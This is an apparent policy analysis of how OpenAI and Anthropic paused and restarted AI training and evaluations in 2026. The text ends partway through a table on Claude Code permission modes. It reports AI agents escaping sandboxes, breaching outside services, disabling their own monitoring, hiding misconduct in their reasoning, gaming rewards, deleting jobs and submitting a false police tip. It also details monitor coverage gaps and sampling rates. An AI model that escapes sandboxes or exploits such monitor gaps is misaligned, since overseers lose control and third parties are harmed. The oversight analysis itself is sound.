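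The test did not require leaving the monitors off. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because a blocked agent would look weaker than it is. A monitor that only reads and raises alarms does not affect the score unless someone acts on an alarm. Removing the other safeguards also made monitoring more necessary. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

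OpenAI had already stopped and restarted these evaluations once. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders to an alert on 27 June traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software service, and OpenAI then discovered they had gained administrator-level access to it. The company blocked the routes it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The condition for restarting was in effect the repair of known faults, but agents found a new one and were back on the internet minutes after midnight on 8 July.

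Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the evaluation continue, which matters at least as much for judging how OpenAI handles its gates.

### Stops and restarts from July to October

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) introduced stricter rules for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company announced a pause in training on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the largest run had restarted. After another escape that month, the company paused frontier model training again for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes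 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or limited | Stated condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI decides for each workload whether it can resume safely |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | The work meets the controls |
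| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | No required result; OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments, attack them in tests and extend monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements are in place |
| 1 September | Access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities | A group of testers comes first, then more users for defensive work |
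| About 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests, repairs, and improved monitoring and shutdown systems |
| September | The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | None reported |

Most of these conditions required OpenAI to finish work, such as installing a control or repairing a fault, rather than to achieve a specific test result. The hold on the largest run came closest to requiring a result, because OpenAI said in August that it would first use smaller-scale training to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's post on the restart gives no results from those smaller runs.

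Small runs also provide limited evidence about large ones. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, it found that agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. Some of this probing had earned rewards, so training reinforced it. A model can therefore behave well in a short run, or at the start of a long one, and worse later. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds that apply during a run, with different thresholds for immediate containment, correction during training and correction before the next run. These would be withdrawal rules in the sense used here, and they matter more in a long training run than a strict test on the first day.

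It is also unclear who decided on each restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. The group and the committee both reviewed the response to the breach. But in late August, OpenAI was still drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

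### The Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it immediately tightened its internal controls. It made the designation on 1 September, after experts had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Acting on the earlier, weaker finding was sensible, because waiting for proof would have left Astra in training and testing for more than three weeks under controls meant for a less capable model.

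Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, but the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In one set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests, would have to stop the remaining 8.5% for Astra. Limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers reduces the number of people who can make such attempts.

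OpenAI also tested whether the model would repeat the behaviour seen in July. It placed tempting targets in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, whereas Astra never did. The post doesn't state the number of tests. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, which could mean many attempts over a large training run. The test also covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about and had trained its models to avoid.

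### The September escape and the October restart

About three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services. They used these to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had barred internet access.

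This was a stronger test than replaying old failures, because the agents could find faults that nobody had anticipated. But finding many flaws is also a reason to expect more. If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it probably finds about 40% of all flaws. Its eight flaws would then be 40% of a total of about 20. The teams know of 14 between them, which leaves about six. If both teams use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

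OpenAI summarised the result by saying it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The restart therefore depended on the monitors as well as the repaired sandboxes.

The July breach was one of many times that OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted environment. After the breach, the company began a review that has led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

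In September, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). If that was the reason, this is the clearest case in the sequence of a bad test result keeping a gate closed. But cancelling the launch controls only the risk to customers. OpenAI can still use an unreleased model in research and testing, as it did with the model behind the July breach.

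### What the monitors cover

On 29 October OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system in a post. The table combines the coverage claims in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* with a fuller account of the post. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Models and setting | Activity that OpenAI says it monitors |
|---|---|
| Models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, inside OpenAI | Every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model runs with tools |
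| Models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, inside OpenAI | Most workloads, including training and evaluations |
| Internal use of Codex | All traffic |
| Models above the Critical cyber threshold, used by customers | Some use with tools, without routine review by OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's October claim includes every evaluation of its most capable models, which closes the gap behind the July breach for those models. For the next class down, "most" could mean 60% or 99%. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and the October wording doesn't show how fully it meets that requirement. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the July monitoring, and that OpenAI says it has fixed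 most of them, although the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

The system works in stages because reading everything closely would be expensive. First, small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the recent conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

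OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the agents it monitors, although the figure varies considerably between workloads. This overhead gives every team a reason to ask for an exemption, so a gate needs an explicit rule about who can grant one.

The probes can miss unwanted actions, so OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. This sample adds little protection by itself. If the probes flag 90 of 100 unwanted actions, the sample will include, on average, 0.5 of the 10 they miss.

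The sample is much more useful for measuring what the probes miss. If it contains four unwanted actions, the probes probably missed about 80. If it contains none, OpenAI could rule out only totals above 58 with 95% confidence, because a 5% sample has about a 5% chance (0.95^58) of skipping all of 58 missed actions. These estimates assume that the second stage recognises every unwanted action it reads and that OpenAI samples actions independently. If OpenAI samples whole sessions instead, and one session contains all the unwanted actions, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include none of them.

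NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the second stage. The reported exception does not cover evaluations, the kind of workload in which the July breach began. The quality of the probes therefore matters a great deal for evaluations.

### Recall and concealment

OpenAI did not publish detection rates with its October coverage claims. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. It found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more unwanted actions than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. This comparison helps a company choose a monitor, but an autonomy gate requires knowing what share of unwanted actions the chosen monitor catches.

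That share may be lowest for Astra-level agents, which have the highest coverage. OpenAI monitors everything they do with tools, but the records may be less informative. The monitors rely heavily on an agent's chain of thought, which The Stack reported is harder to monitor in Astra than in earlier models. OpenAI also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

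If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it, as OpenAI has observed in earlier research. When a training sample sets off a monitor, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the run. This keeps the monitor useful, but an unwanted action that earned a reward can still become more likely. OpenAI has to discourage such actions by other means, such as scoring systems that recognise cheating or reward an agent for stopping when a task is impossible.

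### How fast someone can stop a run

The March monitor reviewed a session only after it had ended. The October system reviews frontier training and internal Codex sessions while they are in progress, after every turn and each time an agent condenses its record of past steps to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. High-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

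If these three times hold, about 75 minutes could pass between an unwanted action and a pause. That would have been quick enough for the July agents, which took days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. It would have been too slow for the long-running model that escaped its sandbox and published its work on GitHub after about an hour. Some critical alerts can now pause a workload automatically, which is the only response likely to be fast enough in such a case.

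The rule about false alarms may matter more than the number of minutes. In June, responders noticed worrying activity but let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the activity was harmless.

False alarms also limit who receives an alert and when. Only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from other workloads reach them during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off urgent alerts for internal Codex traffic. Monitoring coverage of that traffic is nominally complete, but a serious finding may wait much longer for a response. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

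### One live detection and one replay

OpenAI supports its claims about speed with a live case and a reconstruction. The live case is the September escape, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later. Nobody had staged the escape, and the result includes the human response, so it is good evidence that the system can work under real conditions. It is almost worthless as a measure of recall, because by the formula for clean records, one success in one trial rules out only miss rates above 95%, and any escapes the monitors missed might never have been discovered.

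OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in July with its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This shows that monitoring the evaluation could have made a large difference. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this type of behaviour, so the replay tested them on a case they had been adjusted to catch.

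The replay also does not show what people would have done with the warning. OpenAI's own timeline casts doubt on its belief that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could access external services. By the morning of 9 July, about 44 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed secrets, agents were running code in a customer's workload at another company, Modal. An alert a little more than 30 hours before the breach would have come too late to prevent that.

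### A safety case before the work starts

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends to demand a safety case for how it monitors each type of workload, and to have its systems automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet the standard. The plan followed several cases in which OpenAI's agents launched new workloads with monitoring turned off. It would change the default by requiring an argument that work is safe before the work could go ahead.

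*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. For a frontier training run, a safety case would have to argue that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, that the sandbox would contain an attempt, that the monitors would detect it, and that someone could stop it in time. Each claim needs evidence specific to the model and its training environment.

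By that standard, the public evidence for the October restart is uneven. The attack tests and repairs support the claim about the sandbox. The September detection gives some support to the claim about stopping a run in time. The evidence that the monitors would notice an attempt is weaker, because OpenAI has published the monitors' coverage but not their recall. The tempting-target tests support the claim about the model's behaviour, but they were done on the pre-release version of Astra, and the largest run was meant to produce later versions.

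Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, offer a stricter test. They come from safety assurance, a field that has used safety cases since the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. They criticise AI researchers for borrowing the term while concentrating on the moment of deployment. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and lasts until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. In too many AI safety cases, they argue, the developer shows only that it looked for problems in a finished model and found none.

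OpenAI's plan answers part of this criticism because it would cover both training and testing, but dividing the safety cases by category of workload creates another problem. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another, and the July breach illustrates their point. Agents first used the software service as a message board during training in May, and the model behind the breach was trained while that board existed. In July, agents running that model built a new board during an evaluation. A safety case for the evaluation alone could easily have missed behavior that began in training, or a weakness in a service that both workloads shared.

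A safety case covering a system's whole life would also have to cover decisions made before any training run. Feakins and colleagues give the example of managers weighing the risks of a model that performs better but whose chain of thought is harder to read. OpenAI faces much the same trade-off with Astra. If the company relies on reading an agent's reasoning, its safety case weakens when that reasoning becomes harder to read, even if the monitor and its coverage stay the same. OpenAI should consider this before the training that makes the reasoning harder to read.

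Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision already made. Automatic termination could encourage this. A computer can check whether a monitor is running and whether someone has filed an approved document, but it can't easily judge the document's argument. If it checks only that the document exists, teams will learn to produce one whether or not its argument is sound. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

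Both concerns support dividing decisions between software and people. OpenAI could have software enforce simple conditions, such as ending any workload that has no working monitor, and have people who don't depend on the run's success judge the rest. The software would need a separate record of every running workload, such as the cluster's own log of computing use. The people would need authority to stop a run when new evidence undermines the original case. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. The revised framework would be the natural place to set out these rules and the results that would keep a run from starting.

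## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2026 rewrite

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment.

### A threshold, safeguards and a pledge

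Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 others have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

Under the original design, Anthropic defined a dangerous capability, set out the safeguards that a model with that capability would need, and pledged to hold the model back until those safeguards were in place. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to apply the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to models that crossed it. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and security against theft of the model. From October 2024, Anthropic also had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and could not rely on a lack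 of evidence that the model was dangerous.

The safeguards did not cover everyone who used the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the gap affected traffic from roughly 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model search the stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, a required safeguard was missing from this traffic for eleven months, and the pledge had no effect because nobody had noticed the gap.

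### What version 3.0 changed

The table compares the earlier policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commitment | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | To publish the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead |
| Other developers' conduct | Makes no difference to what Anthropic must do | Helps determine whether Anthropic must delay |
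| Safeguards for more capable models | Safety levels with required controls | Plans for the company, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are missing | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic delays in two scenarios |
| Published documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

A Risk Report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these public goals, but that they are not hard commitments.

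The two remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

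Neither duty applies if several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, which may well be the most likely situation. Both duties also depend on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

### The reasons and the objection

Anthropic argues mainly that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the paused company loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, because it can't yet say which tests or safeguards those models will need.

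Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the old pledge was never absolute, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow, but it says the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how competitors react.

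The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that the purpose of such a policy was to agree in advance what the company would do if certain things happened. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise it would write loose ones from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending.

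Karnofsky's point about the old exception weakens the case for the rewrite as well as the case against it. If Anthropic could already drop its pledge when competitors raced ahead, it did not need to remove the pledge for that reason. The rewrite made going ahead the default. Anthropic previously had to justify proceeding without the safeguards, but now it has to delay only if it finds that one of two narrow scenarios applies.

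### What still binds Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. By 8 July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision in less than five months.

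Some revisions were clarifications, and others changed the thresholds. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz worries that, for biological weapons, the threshold now covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

Anthropic had also relaxed its rules after failing to meet them. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, poorer tests. That may be true, but a company that sets its own deadlines could give a reason like this whenever it missed one.

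The remaining constraints are mostly procedural. Employees can read the unredacted Risk Reports and report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. These arrangements make it harder to weaken a gate quietly, but they don't give anyone outside Anthropic's own governance the power to keep it closed.

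### Twice the pace of AI progress

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. For now, a model crosses it if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that progress here means overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

AI can speed up researchers much more than it speeds up research progress. Suppose an advance takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 working and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the researchers' speed, the advance takes 75 days, so progress is only a third faster. Even if their work took no time, the pace would only double. A company could therefore automate much of its research without reaching the threshold.

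AI must also have caused the acceleration. Progress can speed up because a company buys more computers or has a good idea, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI assistance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend on the company's capability index, but the company believes AI assistance did not cause the jump.

Anthropic also tests whether its models could replace its researchers. CoBench, an internal test, uses technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often a model finds the underlying cause. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

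In August the company concluded that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It was less confident than before, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Public tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

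The previous policy had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the twofold one. Anthropic thus removed a gate criterion as its models were approaching it, although it did not stop considering the risks of less capable models, since version 3.0 also added a category for AI systems that might sabotage important work, including research inside AI companies.

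Anthropic employees judge whether the new criterion is met. The company's experts draft the assessment, other employees review it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

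METR reviewed the assessment in Anthropic's February Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic's assessment relied substantially on evidence that is not public. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a highly capable model, which for AI research means one that has reached the twofold threshold. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached that threshold, so if it wrongly concluded that a model had not, the policy would not require an outside review.

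### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of it Claude does on its own. The share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads" the work under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

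"Supervision" could mean that a person still approves the consequential steps, which would put work that Claude leads at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, or that the person only watches, which would put it at level 5. The index also measures a share of work, while the RSP threshold concerns the pace of progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up, so no value of the index would by itself trigger the threshold.

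Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If they tend to exaggerate Claude's part, the 26% is too high, but that alone would not explain the increase. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, it probably didn't often mistake ordinary work for work that Claude led, because it put less than 1% of February's work at AL4. The increase could still be a rating error if Anthropic changed the rater or if August's work was harder to classify. People could test both possibilities by rating a random sample from both months without knowing which month each item came from.

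### How much agent activity the monitors read

As Claude leads more research, human supervisors see less of each step, and oversight depends more on automated monitoring. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a system that checks internal activity after the fact. The table shows the shares of activity it covered for most internal users in mid-July, as quoted by Mowshowitz and summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

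| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a significant effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
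| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Anything the output-only monitor flags also goes to the fuller monitor, which reads about half of the text from common agent software at some point. The table gives shares of traffic, whereas the index measures research work, so the table doesn't show how much of the 26% the monitors reached. Readers could tell only if Anthropic reported coverage separately for the work Claude leads.

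A small sample can reveal common behaviour but will usually miss rare events. If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 25% chance of reading each one, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one. If the chance per action is 0.2%, the chance of reading at least one falls to 2%, and it is only 18% even with 100 harmful actions.

Later stages of the monitoring miss more cases. A second filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz notes that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. Researchers then read about 50 records a week. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI system with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those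 Anthropic already knew about.

One incident happened entirely outside this system. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It says new controls would very likely block this bypass. At the end of August, it said it had extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its frontier models.

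### Pauses outside the policy

Anthropic paused parts of its work several times in 2026. Its main account of these pauses, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes none of them to an RSP threshold. Cyberattacks, which prompted the summer pauses, are not among the main risks for which the policy sets thresholds.

In April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training. This gate had a clear condition, although reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

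In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments whose defects allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the incidents that summer, because these defects are much rarer in ordinary training.

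On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching their records. A week later, it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, starting in April. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter that the first case went undetected for about three months and that the search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

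In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to quit the exercise. A configuration fault prevented it from quitting, and it eventually broke into another organisation's machine, which it had misidentified as part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

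In all four cases, someone had left internet access open while telling the model that it had none. Anthropic also admitted that its monitoring had mostly not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap before the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic resumed internal cyber evaluations after moving the riskiest to stronger sandboxes and building a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every external partner testing a pre-release model with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Partners should normally run tests without internet access, have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also tell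 the model which actions are prohibited, rather than claim those actions are impossible, and monitor each run live.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed pending human review or an improved classifier. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" but was not slowing development broadly.

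### A police tip found after ten weeks

Anthropic then extended its search to evaluations where models were supposed to use the internet. On 9 October it published further cases, which it considers much less serious than the earlier break-ins. In one, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after failing to open the practice copy.

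The most troubling delay involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a form for tips about an unsolved homicide, invented a sighting and submitted it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example text and did not intend to deceive anyone.

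According to the police, the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The tip did no known harm because the department's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, not because of Anthropic's monitoring. As with the GitHub submission by OpenAI's long-running model, blocking internet access is a more reliable control than faster review, because a false tip can mislead an investigation as soon as someone reads it. Anthropic has stopped live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. ITmedia's account doesn't include a detection rate or response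 time that would count as confirmation.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Evaluators embedded in the company could close some of the gaps in the RSP. Under version 3.0, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. Embedded evaluators could examine the evidence before that decision. They could also compare the monitors' records with the cluster's log of running jobs, and so find agents like the ones that deleted the jobs. But if evaluators can only report what they find, Anthropic's executives still make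 the decisions. To change that, the company would have to let evaluators delay a run or a release, at least until the board had heard their objection.

The RSP bars organisations that review Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and bars individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone there. It also says that reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. If Anthropic applied the same rules to embedded evaluators, a large consulting company such as Accenture could pass even if it earned a lot from helping clients adopt Claude, because it would have plenty of other business and wouldn't need to own Anthropic shares. Its income from Claude work would still give it a reason to avoid a finding that delayed Anthropic's next model.

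A stricter rule would count money earned from selling or installing a developer's products as a financial interest, and require evaluators to publish how much they earn this way. Who chooses the evaluators also matters. Since April the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, which gives the executives less control. Having a regulator or an industry body choose them would give more protection, because the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

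## How Claude Code moved from permission prompts to automatic approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and uses the network, and the developer chooses how much of this it may do without asking. Until August 2026, a new session normally started in a mode where the agent asked the developer before almost every change. Most interactive sessions now start in a mode where a second AI model gives the approvals.

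### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the settings a user can pick from.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also edits project files and runs common file commands | Code the user is already reviewing |
| Plan | Reads and explores, but normally changes nothing until the user approves a plan | Studying a project before changing it |
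| Auto | Everything that passes the automatic checks | Long tasks |
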